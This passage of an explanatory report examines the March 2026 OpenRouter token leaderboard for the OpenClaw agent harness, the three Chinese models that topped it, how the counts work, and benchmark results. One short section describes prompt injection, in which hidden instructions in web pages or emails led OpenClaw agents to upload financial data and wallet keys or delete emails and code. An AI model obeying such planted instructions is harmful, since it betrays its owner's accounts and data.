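# The OpenClaw leaderboard and the Chinese models that topped it in March 2026

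## What are OpenClaw, OpenRouter and the three models?

OpenClaw is a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a person's computer. In March 2026 three Chinese AI models held the top places on a leaderboard for it. City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (13 March 2026) reported that Step 3.5 Flash, from the Shanghai company StepFun, ranked first, followed by Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI and M2.5 from MiniMax. The ranking that matches the article comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, which counts how much text each model processes for OpenClaw users. The article calls OpenClaw an open-source "testing ground", which is misleading because OpenClaw doesn't test anything.

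### Tokens, APIs and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a common word or part of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. A 3,000-word article is therefore about 4,000 tokens. Companies charge for models by the token and also measure their use in tokens. City News Service put the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter at 4.2 trillion tokens for the week ending 8 March.

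Most people use a model through a chat page. Programs use it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, usually over the internet. *Step 3.5 Flash*, the model card StepFun published with the model's files, describes the steps. The user opens an account and receives a key, a long password that identifies the account to bill. The user's program then sends a request containing the key, the name of the model and the messages to answer. The seller's computers, rather than the user's, run the model and return the reply. Switching to another model can be as simple as changing the key, the model's name and the address where the program sends its requests.

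An agent is a program that lets a model act in repeated steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, such as a request to open a file. The program opens the file and sends its contents to the model, which replies with the next request. This continues until the model returns a final answer, so one instruction from the user can lead to many API requests.

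### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded the software company PSPDFKit, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. Clawdbot was a play on Claude, the family of models made by the American company Anthropic. Because Anthropic complained about its trademark, Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January. He disliked the sound of that and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. By 2 March, about 247,000 users of GitHub, the site that hosts the code, had starred the project. By then, Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw.

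OpenClaw is an "agentic harness", as Gordon explained in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026), an article for *Fortune*. It contains no model of its own but supplies one with instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. The program runs on the user's own machine. The user gives it orders through a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord, and it can check email, answer routine messages or make a reservation. Users extend it with "skills", folders that each hold a text file explaining how to do a particular job and which tools to call.

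Users have to connect a model to the harness and can choose almost any, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek. An OpenClaw leaderboard is possible only because users can choose among different companies' models.

Such a helper is risky because it needs wide access to its owner's accounts. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Gordon reported that attackers had tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and that in other cases agents had deleted emails and code.

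These worries dampened enthusiasm in the West more than in China, where people began to speak of "raising a lobster", after the program's red lobster logo. On one Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the technology company Tencent to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install it at a customer's home or office, and also offered to remove it. A district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies. The large Chinese cloud companies released their own versions, as did two of the three developers on the leaderboard, MiniMax with MaxClaw and Moonshot AI with Kimi Claw. But that same month the central authorities warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises against installing OpenClaw on work devices.

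### OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a company that sells access to other companies' models through a single API. Its customers are mainly software developers, who would otherwise need a separate account and separate code for every model they wanted to try. According to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, OpenRouter served millions of developers and offered more than 500 models from more than 80 providers as of August 2026. A provider is a company, sometimes the model's developer, that runs models on its own computers and sells the use of them.

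According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers buy credits in advance. When a customer's program sends a request, OpenRouter forwards it to a provider of the chosen model. If that provider returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next one. The provider reports how many tokens it processed, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the customer's credits. Prices usually differ for prompt tokens, which are sent to the model, and completion tokens, which the model generates. Some models also have a free version with a daily limit on requests.

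OpenRouter adds nothing to the providers' prices and earns its money from a fee on credit purchases. It set the fee at 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents (*Simplifying our platform fee*, 2025). The percentage is the same whichever model the customer uses, so OpenRouter has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another in its rankings, though it gains when customers spend more.

By default, OpenRouter records the time, model and number of tokens for each request, but not the text. It therefore knows much more about how much people use a model than about how well the model serves them. Its records also don't cover requests sent directly to a company such as MiniMax or to a model someone runs at home.

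### The three models

StepFun, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are young Chinese companies that compete with much larger firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and is the only one of the three with public accounts. According to Gordon, its 2025 revenue was $79 million, more than 70% of it from outside China, and its net loss was $1.8 billion.

The three companies released their models within just over two weeks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* dates that model's release to 27 January. StepFun released Step 3.5 Flash on 1 February, according to the *Step 3.5 Flash* page of Vultr, a cloud company that offers the model. M2.5 appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 12 February, according to NVIDIA (2026).

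| | Step 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | StepFun | Moonshot AI | MiniMax |
| Release (2026) | 1 February | 27 January | 12 February |
| Total parameters | 196 billion | 1 trillion | 229.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 11 billion | 32 billion | 9.8 billion |
| Experts per layer | 288 | 384 | 256 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Context length | 256K tokens | 256K tokens | 192K tokens |
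| Vocabulary | 128,896 tokens | about 160,000 tokens | 200,064 tokens |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT | Modified MIT |

The technical figures in the first column are StepFun's own, from its model card and its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Those for Kimi K2.5 come from Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, a copy of Moonshot AI's model card. MiniMax announced M2.5 without a parameter count, so the figures here are for the whole M2 family, as published by MiniMax in May in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The family's parameter count closely matches the 228.7 billion that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI hardware, reports in M2.5's own files. The context length is also the family's figure, but it differs somewhat between releases.

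Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. A conventional model uses all of them to process every token. All three models here use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of each layer into many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores every expert, and the model runs only those with the highest scores and combines their outputs. In most layers of Step 3.5 Flash, the router selects 8 of 288 experts, or just under 3%, and one additional shared expert runs on every token. The model uses a larger share of its parameters for each token, 11 billion of 196 billion or nearly 6%, because some parts, such as the shared expert and the attention mechanism described below, always run.

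The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token takes. A mixture of experts can therefore hold the knowledge of a big model while using an amount of calculation closer to that of a small one. Kimi K2.5 has about three times as many active parameters as either of the other two models, so it needs the most calculation per token.

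MiniMax tested whether many small experts work better than fewer large ones by training two small models. Both had 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One had 32 experts per layer and used 2 per token; the other had 128 smaller experts and used 8. The model with 128 experts scored higher on a set of mathematics problems (24.1 against 19.6) and a programming test (32.5 against 29.7), but barely higher on general knowledge (40.2 against 39.8).

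A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. At three quarters of a word per token, 256K tokens is somewhat under 200,000 English words. Agents need long contexts because instructions, tool results and earlier steps pile up during a task. But long contexts take a lot of computation. Models relate each token to the ones before it through a mechanism called attention, and the computation this takes grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

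StepFun and MiniMax made opposite choices about whether to use full attention in every layer. To reduce the amount of calculation, Step 3.5 Flash limits three out of every four attention layers to the last 512 tokens. StepFun compared layouts on a 30-billion-parameter test model and found that full attention in every layer took 2.7 to 2.9 times as much attention calculation. The mixed layout lowered the score on long texts from 28.8 to 27.5, and giving the short-range layers more attention heads (parallel units that each compare tokens in their own way) raised it to 28.2. MiniMax tried a similar mixture at the full size of M2, but scores on two tests with texts of 128K tokens fell from 90 to 72 and from 99 to 93, so it kept full attention throughout the M2 models. We can't tell from these results which company chose better, because they used different models and tests, and MiniMax did not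 try exactly StepFun's fix.

All three developers built their models with agents in mind. StepFun focused mainly on speed. Step 3.5 Flash has small add-on modules that guess the next few tokens, and the main model checks the guesses together instead of producing each token in a separate pass. According to the paper *Step 3.5 Flash*, the model sustained about 170 tokens per second with this method in its first week on OpenRouter. MiniMax focused on giving its model practice. It trained M2.5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. MiniMax says the training used more than 200,000 realistic software environments.

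Kimi K2.5 is the only one of the three that takes images as well as text; its predecessors handled only text, according to Willison's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot AI trained it to split a large job among as many as 100 copies working in parallel, which the company calls an agent swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a training reward that adds together one part for launching copies, one for copies that finish their subtasks, and one for the quality of the overall result. Without the first part, the model tended to do everything itself, and without the second, it could earn reward by launching copies that had nothing useful to do. These two parts shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the overall result is rewarded. At launch, the swarm was a trial feature on Moonshot AI's website.

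The developers released all three models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models. Full open source would also include the training code and data, which an outsider needs to rebuild a model. *Kimi K2.5*, from the European Open Source AI Index, reports that the model's weights were online but that Moonshot AI's public repository contained no code.

The three models also have different licences. Step 3.5 Flash uses Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under the equally permissive MIT licence with an added condition. According to a Hacker News commenter who quoted the condition when the model was released, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". M2.5 also has a modified MIT licence, according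 to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.5*. The licence for M2.7, a later MiniMax model in the same series, forbids commercial use without written permission.

In principle, an OpenClaw user could run any of these models at home without paying for tokens. StepFun kept its model under 200 billion parameters partly to make this possible. When compressed, the model needs about 120 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end desktop can provide. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and would need at least 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Most people benefit from open weights indirectly, because any provider with enough hardware can host such a model and sell access to it, which lets OpenRouter offer its customers several sellers of the same model.

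## What does the OpenClaw leaderboard measure?

The OpenClaw leaderboard measures how many tokens each model processed through OpenRouter for people using OpenClaw. It doesn't measure how well the models did their tasks. If an agent uses a million tokens on a job and fails, those tokens count as much toward its model's ranking as if the job had succeeded.

### Identifying the ranking

City News Service listed the three models in order and wrote that they had swept the leaderboard "recently", but gave no date or token figures. It treated the leaderboard as OpenClaw's own and mentioned OpenRouter only as the platform where people were using more Chinese models. Other accounts from the same weeks identify the ranking more precisely.

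The earliest report, GMT8 Press' *Step 3.5 Flash jumped to the top of the OpenClaw rankings* (2026), dates from 6 March. According to it, Step 3.5 Flash had by then been first in the world for two days by "invocation volume" on OpenClaw, meaning how much OpenClaw users called on it. *Step 3.5 Flash*, a launch post on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, more precisely says the model had been first for a couple of days in daily OpenClaw token consumption, as counted by OpenRouter.

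By 11 March, Kimi K2.5 was first on OpenRouter's monthly list for OpenClaw, followed by Step 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Each had more than 1 trillion tokens, or about 750 billion English words. On 23 March, StepFun announced that Step 3.5 Flash was now first on the monthly list, according to Jiemian News, a Chinese business news site. The model was also first on OpenRouter's weekly list for all uses, not just OpenClaw.

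City News Service published its article on 13 March, between those two dates. The three models in the article were the top three on OpenRouter's monthly list two days earlier. The article's winner, Step 3.5 Flash, led OpenRouter's daily list the week before the article and its monthly list ten days after. From these matches, we can be confident that the article describes OpenRouter's ranking.

OpenClaw is the program whose traffic OpenRouter counts, so calling it a "testing ground" is wrong rather than just imprecise. A testing ground would give every model the same tasks and score the results, so a reader would take first place to mean the best performance. The phrase might be a mistranslation, but no Chinese original of the article has been found that could settle this.

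### Why the order depends on the period

The accounts from March differ on whether Step 3.5 Flash or Kimi K2.5 came first. Both can be right, because OpenRouter publishes separate daily, weekly and monthly lists, which cover the last one, seven and thirty complete days. A model that has recently become popular will lead the daily list well before it leads the monthly one.

Suppose model K processes 40 billion tokens every day. Model S processes 30 billion a day for 24 days, then becomes popular and processes 70 billion a day for the next six. These figures are invented, but they are roughly the same size as the models' actual figures in March.

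| Window | Model K | Model S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 40 billion | 70 billion | S |
| Last 7 days | 280 billion | 450 billion | S |
| Last 30 days | 1,200 billion | 1,140 billion | K |
| Last 30 days, two days later | 1,200 billion | 1,220 billion | S |

Each day, model S's monthly total gains 70 billion tokens and loses the 30 billion from the oldest day, so it grows by 40 billion. Model S passes model K on the monthly list two days later, even though nobody changed their habits in those two days.

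A model's release date affects its token total for the same reason. On 11 March the thirty-day window reached back to 9 February. M2.5 came out on 12 February, so it had no tokens for the first three days of the window, while the other two models were available throughout.

City News Service could have used a daily or weekly list, or a monthly list from just after Step 3.5 Flash overtook Kimi K2.5, which happened between 11 and 23 March. OpenRouter's public data isn't enough to determine which list it used. The downloadable daily totals go back to 1 January 2025, but they give only the date, model and number of tokens, with no breakdown by program. The choice of list affects the order of the top two models, but all the lists rank models by total tokens.

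### How a request reaches the ranking

Suppose a user has connected OpenClaw to Step 3.5 Flash through OpenRouter and asks it to summarise the morning's email. OpenClaw's request to OpenRouter includes several headers, which are short labelled lines that describe the request. According to *OpenRouter*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the HTTP-Referer header contains the address of OpenClaw's website, another header gives the name "OpenClaw" for display, and a third assigns the program to categories such as "personal-agent".

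OpenRouter uses the HTTP-Referer address to decide which program to credit with the tokens, a process called app attribution. The mid-March 2026 version of OpenRouter's *App Attribution* describes the address as the primary identifier for rankings. OpenClaw sends the same address for every user, so OpenRouter can add their tokens together. The system is older than OpenClaw. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, Willison (2025) described how the same headers credited a plugin he had written with the tokens its users consumed.

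A header is text that a program supplies about itself, and OpenRouter's instructions describe no check that it is true. A modified copy of OpenClaw that kept the original address would presumably count as OpenClaw. Some real OpenClaw traffic can also be missed, because OpenClaw leaves out the headers if the user points it at a proxy, a server that passes requests on to another server. Requests that the proxy forwarded to OpenRouter would count as OpenClaw's only if the proxy added the headers back.

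OpenRouter adds together the prompt tokens and completion tokens that the provider reports. If the model receives 20,000 tokens of instructions and emails and writes a 500-token summary, the request adds 20,500 tokens to the model's total in the ranking. If the agent needs several requests to finish the job, each one adds to the total.

OpenRouter adds the sum to a daily total. Its days follow Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours behind Shanghai, so a request sent from Shanghai at 7 a.m. on 6 March counts towards 5 March. This makes little difference to a monthly list but can affect the order when two models are close on a single day.

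OpenRouter counts each model variant separately, so the free and paid versions of a model appear as two entries in its overall rankings, and each can rank lower than the two would combined. This could matter for Step 3.5 Flash, because the Product Hunt post recommended trying it in OpenClaw with OpenRouter's free quota. It is less clear whether the list for OpenClaw also separates free use. In autumn 2026 OpenRouter's overall ranking included free versions of MiniMax M3.1 Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but in early December its *OpenClaw* page listed both models without the word "free". That page may combine the versions or omit the label.

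OpenRouter also ranks each release of a model separately, so a model could miss first place even if its releases together had the most tokens. On the December page, one release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was second with 1.54 trillion tokens for the month, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was third with 1.41 trillion, and an earlier release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was fourth with 965 billion. The two DeepSeek releases together had about 2.5 trillion, which would still have been second to the 3.03 trillion of StepFun's Step 5 Preview.

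Tokens are also an inconsistent unit, because each developer has its own tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, the documentation for its downloadable data, states that the counts come from each provider's own tokenizer, so tokens aren't directly comparable between providers. A larger vocabulary tends to contain longer pieces, so the same text would usually come to fewer tokens with M2.5, which has the largest vocabulary of the three models. If one model's tokenizer produced 10% more tokens than a rival's for the same text, that model could lead by 5% while processing less text.

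Before adding up the totals, OpenRouter removes requests that a user or program keeps private, so the rankings can't show how much private use there was or which models it involved.

### Which rules were public in March 2026

Only some of these rules appear in OpenRouter's documentation from the time of the sweep. The others come from later pages.

| Rule | In OpenRouter's documentation by mid-March 2026? |
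|---|---|
| The HTTP-Referer address identifies the program | Yes |
| Only programs that send headers appear in app rankings | Yes |
| App rankings cover a day, a week or a month | Yes |
| A model's total is prompt tokens plus completion tokens | Later |
| Days follow UTC, and windows end with the last complete day | Later |
| Free and other variants have separate totals | Later |
| Private requests don't count | Later |
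| Each provider's own tokenizer determines its counts | Later |
| A new program can ask to stay out of public rankings | Later |

The mid-March page referred to total token consumption across all models and offered developers a breakdown of their programs' prompt and completion tokens. It didn't give the formula for ranking models.

OpenRouter was probably already counting by the later rules in March. Its downloadable data uses the same definition for every day since the start of 2025, adding prompt and completion tokens, using UTC days and counting variants separately. The dataset's March 2026 figures therefore follow the same rules as its autumn figures. There is less evidence that OpenRouter was already excluding private requests in March, because it could have introduced that exclusion at any time.

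The rules for headers changed more visibly. In mid-March OpenRouter described all of them as optional, although only programs that sent them could appear in the rankings. In a later version of the page, OpenRouter required HTTP-Referer for attribution and added a setting that lets a developer hide a program. The setting works only when a program first appears on OpenRouter, so a user of an established program such as OpenClaw can't use it to remove the program from the rankings.

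OpenClaw's documentation of its headers also seems to date from after the sweep. On 15 March, OpenClaw's *OpenRouter* (2026) was a very short page of setup instructions. But OpenRouter dates OpenClaw's activity on the marketplace to January 2026, and OpenRouter's system could credit a program only through a header, so OpenClaw must have been sending one before its documentation mentioned it.

The example configuration in the March instructions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so people who copied it unchanged added to Claude's total. Later instructions start users on "auto", a setting that lets OpenRouter choose a model for each request. The March leaderboard may therefore reflect users' own choices more closely than later ones do.

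### What OpenRouter says about its rankings

OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks the top 20 models over the last thirty days. OpenRouter says the list reflects "adoption, not model quality or benchmark performance". On its main rankings page, it adds that none of its usage charts "measures users or spend" or ranks models by accuracy.

The leaderboard counts tokens rather than users, so "adoption" slightly overstates what it measures. One trillion tokens over thirty days is about 33 billion a day. A model would rank the same whether that total came from fewer than 7,000 users whose agents each consumed 5 million tokens a day or from more than 300,000 users whose agents each consumed 100,000.

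The ranking also doesn't measure how much money a model earns. City News Service reported that M2.5 cost about 30 cents per million input tokens, against roughly $5 for some top American models. At those prices, 100 billion input tokens on one of the American models would bring in $500,000, more than the $300,000 from 1 trillion on M2.5. Actual revenue would differ, since output tokens are priced separately and free use brings in nothing.

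Counting requests instead of tokens can change the ranking. One of OpenRouter's charts groups requests by length. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, jev-1.13 received 603 million requests in the 10,000-token group, more than any other model named there, but it wasn't in the top ten by tokens for the day, the week or the month. Many short requests can add up to fewer tokens than a smaller number of long ones, so ranking by tokens favours models that people use for long tasks.

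OpenRouter reports accuracy in a separate section of its site. The scores there come from the testing services Artificial Analysis and Design Arena, and from benchmarks that OpenRouter runs itself, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. None of these tests is specific to OpenClaw, though other groups have built tests from OpenClaw tasks.

OpenRouter suggests that its OpenClaw list can help people choose the best models for their own setup. Heavy use over a month is weak evidence that a model is good enough for its users, because running an agent takes time and often money, and people who find a model useless will probably switch. But people may also use a model heavily because it is cheap or free, or because its developer has promoted it well, and a token count can't distinguish between these explanations.

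### OpenClaw use that bypasses OpenRouter

OpenClaw users can bypass OpenRouter, and therefore its count, by connecting directly to a developer's API, using a subscription they already have, or running a model on their own hardware.

According to the 22 March 2026 versions of OpenClaw's *Anthropic* and *OpenAI* documentation pages, users could connect directly to either company with an API key, billed by the token, or with a subscription. A subscription was attractive for an agent because it had a flat monthly price, while an API bill grows with every request. Anyone already paying for a Claude subscription had a good reason to use it instead of paying for the same model again through OpenRouter.

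#### Claude subscriptions

In March, users could run OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, although Anthropic's written terms appeared to forbid it. The connection used OAuth, which gives a program a credential to act for a logged-in user. The user ran a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and pasted the resulting credential into OpenClaw. The documentation recommended this method for "using your Claude subscription". It had some disadvantages compared with an API key, such as no control over caching.

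The contradiction began in February. Abyzov's *Anthropic Just Banned OAuth Token Usage in Third-Party Tools* quoted new wording from Anthropic that limited OAuth tokens to Claude Code and the Claude website. Using them in any other product, tool or service was "not permitted". OpenClaw users thought they were about to lose access. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, then apologised for the confusion and wrote that nothing was changing, AI Agents Gone Wild reported the same day in *When documentation updates go wrong*. But the restrictive wording stayed in place. The software newsletter Engineer's Codex wrote that Anthropic intended to allow personal use and local experiments but expected businesses to use API keys.

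Anthropic ended the arrangement on 4 April, about three weeks after the City News Service article. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, it told customers that their subscription limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". It said these tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the company hadn't built its subscriptions for such use, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Agents sometimes ran around the clock on plans that cost $20 a month.

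Claude remained available in OpenClaw to users who paid through Anthropic's API or bought "extra usage" on top of a subscription, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Both methods send requests to Anthropic, so neither would add to Claude's total on OpenRouter. Only people who responded by moving to OpenRouter would show up there, whether they kept using Claude or switched to another model. Some users considered running models at home, which would also keep their use out of the ranking.

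The rules remained confusing for months. Steinberger, posting on Hacker News as steipete, said he had spent time building support for Claude Code's command-line program because Cherny had publicly allowed OpenClaw to work through it. Anthropic's systems still blocked parts of OpenClaw's instructions to the model, and he called the situation a "weird limbo".

In May Anthropic announced a compromise that would give subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools such as OpenClaw, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. According to VentureBeat, the credit was worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, covered usage at API prices, and expired if unused. Anthropic planned to start on 15 June but paused the change that day. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, third-party apps would still draw on subscription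 limits "for now".

This doesn't quite match what some users saw. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, reproduces a warning in Pi, another agent program, that people logging in with a Claude subscription would pay for extra usage by the token. The blogger reported that billing worked this way. Anthropic may have treated different kinds of connection differently.

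Anthropic's more recent terms are clearer. Its *Legal and compliance* page bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own programs or sending requests through their users' subscriptions, but people may still log in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. By June OpenClaw could run the user's own installed copy of Claude Code, which looks closer to what these terms allow than pasting a credential did. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its plans.

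#### ChatGPT and Chinese subscriptions

The position for ChatGPT was simpler. OpenClaw's March documentation explained how to sign in with a ChatGPT subscription through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and stated that OpenAI "explicitly supports" this in tools like OpenClaw. That is OpenClaw's description of OpenAI's policy. Steinberger had by then announced he was joining OpenAI, so he was well placed to know the policy but not independent. In the Hacker News discussion after Anthropic's change, a commenter was unsure whether OpenAI had made an official statement but said that its employees had publicly approved such logins. OpenAI evidently didn't close the method soon afterwards, because Docker, a software company, offered the same ChatGPT sign-in for its own agent program in the summer of 2026.

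Chinese developers also offered access to their models outside OpenRouter. The Product Hunt post offered StepFun's API as an alternative to the free quota. On 23 March, StepFun boasted of its places on OpenRouter's lists while announcing Step Plan, a monthly subscription designed for OpenClaw and AI coding. Customers who moved from OpenRouter to Step Plan would lower the model's place in the ranking that StepFun was using to advertise it. By June, OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page also pointed readers to subscription options from MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

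The missing traffic therefore includes both American and Chinese models, and OpenRouter's records can't show how much there was of each. Claude's share may have been large in March, because Anthropic complained about the strain from subscribers running outside agents, and none of that use counted on OpenRouter. But Anthropic's statements don't include the number of tokens OpenClaw consumed, so we can't correct the ranking or tell whether Claude would have been in the top three.

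### How a less popular model can come first

Suppose 1,000 people use OpenClaw, and 700 prefer model A while 300 prefer model B. Most of model A's users have a subscription with its developer, so only 200 connect through OpenRouter. All 300 of model B's users do. Model B is cheap, and its users leave it running for longer, so each consumes 5 million tokens a day, compared with 2 million for each model A user.

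| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer it | 700 | 300 |
| Users who connect through OpenRouter | 200 | 300 |
| Tokens per user per day | 2 million | 5 million |
| All tokens per day | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Tokens per day that OpenRouter counts | 0.4 billion | 1.5 billion |

Model B leads OpenRouter's ranking with almost four times as many tokens as model A, although 70% of users prefer model A. Model B's heavier use per person would be enough to put it first, by 1.5 billion tokens to 1.4 billion, even if OpenRouter counted all usage. Leaving out subscribers would also be enough by itself. If everyone used 2 million tokens a day, OpenRouter would count 0.6 billion for model B and 0.4 billion for model A.

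In the example, model B's users might consume more tokens because the model is cheap and they give it more work. But part of its lead could also come from being worse at the job. It might write at greater length, or make mistakes and have to try again, and so need 5 million tokens for the same work that model A completes with 2 million.

Something similar can happen in real data, at least for a small program. On 3 August 2025, users of Willison's plugin consumed about 520 million tokens through OpenRouter, 480 million of them with a single model, Qwen3 14B. Willison guessed that "someone" had been running a lot of traffic through it. If he was right, one person's traffic made up more than 90% of the day's total and decided which model came first. OpenClaw had far more users than the plugin, so one person couldn't have produced the trillion-token totals of March 2026, but a small group of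 heavy users could still have strongly affected the ranking.

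## Were the three models the best at OpenClaw tasks?

In most tests from spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better at OpenClaw tasks than Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5. On some tests the three Chinese models came close to the best open-weight models, and they cost a small fraction of what Claude did. Which of the three did best depended on the test.

A capability benchmark gives every model a fixed set of tasks and scores how well it does them. Three benchmarks from that spring cover OpenClaw tasks or similar ones. A fourth test, OpenClaw Arena, compares models on tasks that users submit.

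| | PinchBench | Claw-Eval | OpenClaw Arena | WildClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Kilo Code, a software company | Peking University and the University of Hong Kong | A single developer | Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities |
| Size in spring 2026 | 23 tasks | 104 tasks, later 300 | More than 300 comparisons | 60 tasks |
| Kind of task | Short office and coding jobs | Office work, later also media and dialogue | Anything users submit | Long jobs with many steps |
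| Grader | Code and Claude Opus | Code and AI models | An AI model | Code and GPT-5.4 |
| Attempts at each task | Varies by model | 3 | 1 per comparison | Several, averaged |

### PinchBench

PinchBench runs each model inside OpenClaw on 23 short jobs. The jobs, listed in Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, include turning a request into a calendar file, looking up a share price, politely declining a meeting, sorting an inbox by urgency and remembering a fact from one session to the next. Code checks anything with a definite answer, such as whether a file exists. Claude Opus grades the quality of writing against a detailed scale, and some tasks use both methods. The site ranks models separately by success rate, speed and cost.

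The leader changed several times in a few weeks. Steinberger shared an early table in which Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, ranked first. BestHub's *How PinchBench Ranks OpenClaw AI Agents Across Real‑World Tasks*, a repost of early results, also puts Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1, the predecessor of M2.5, in the top three by success rate. It lists M2.5 as the fastest model and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as the cheapest. By 11 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate.

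Published PinchBench scores for the same model often conflict because some come from the model's best run and others are the average of all its runs. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Chinese coding model, gives both figures as of 25 March.

| Model | Best run (%) | Average (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 82.3 | 5.1 |
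| MiniMax M2.7 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 75.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM-5 | 86.4 | 80.3 | 6.1 |

GPT-5.4 was first by best run and Claude Opus 4.6 by average. Three days later Claude took the lead from GPT-5.4 with 93.3%, a margin of 2.83 points, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That implies a score of about 90.5% for GPT-5.4, the same as its best run in the table. The ranking therefore seems to have used best runs, so one good run was enough to change the leader.

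A model's best score also tends to rise with the number of runs. Suppose each run is equally likely to score 75%, 80% or 85%. The expected average is 80% however many times the model runs, but the chance of scoring 85% at least once rises from 33% with one run to 87% with five. Averages are therefore fairer when some models have had more runs than others.

Kimi K2.5's average score was very close to those of the leading American models. OpenClaw Report (2026) gives March averages of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 80.1% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi is the only one of the three Chinese models in the report's list. Each of the 23 tasks is worth about 4.3 points, so Kimi trailed Claude by about a sixth of one task. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super scored higher than all of them, at 84.7%.

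These results suggest that Kimi K2.5 could handle short, simple jobs about as well as Claude, but PinchBench had serious faults at the time. Kilo Code acknowledged in *PinchBench 2.0 is here* that it had ranked models by their average score on the tasks they completed, regardless of how many they had attempted. A model that did one easy task perfectly could outrank a model that did all 23 and scored 94.8%. At least one task was nearly impossible, and the grader sometimes started before it had the full record of a run.

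The first fault may explain an odd result from around June. Kilo Code's *Best Models for OpenClaw* gives Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, an average score of 91.0% and a best score of 100%. Its average time was 1 minute 19 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.8's fast version took more than two and a half hours. Kimi K2.6 probably ran only a small part of the benchmark, but the page recommends it as the fastest model and the best value. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives Kimi K2.6 only 80.7% in a table from early July.

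Kilo Code also has a commercial interest in PinchBench, because the benchmark could bring customers to the hosted version of OpenClaw that it sells. The recommendations page has buttons for trying each model there. The company has little obvious reason to favour one developer, since it offers more than 500 models without a markup.

Model developers have a more direct interest. Xiaomi advertised MiMo-V2-Pro as third in the world on PinchBench with 81.0%, when Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 81.5%. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed the benchmark in a keynote and highlighted Nemotron 3 Super's result, according to Kilo Code's *PinchBench v2*. The tasks and grading code are public, so a developer could also train a model to do well on the benchmark.

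By 2 July the newer KAT-Coder-V2.5 averaged 94.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 93.5%, which left little room for improvement. Version 2 of PinchBench has 148 tasks, rewards models for completing more of them and reports how much scores vary between runs.

### Claw-Eval and consistency

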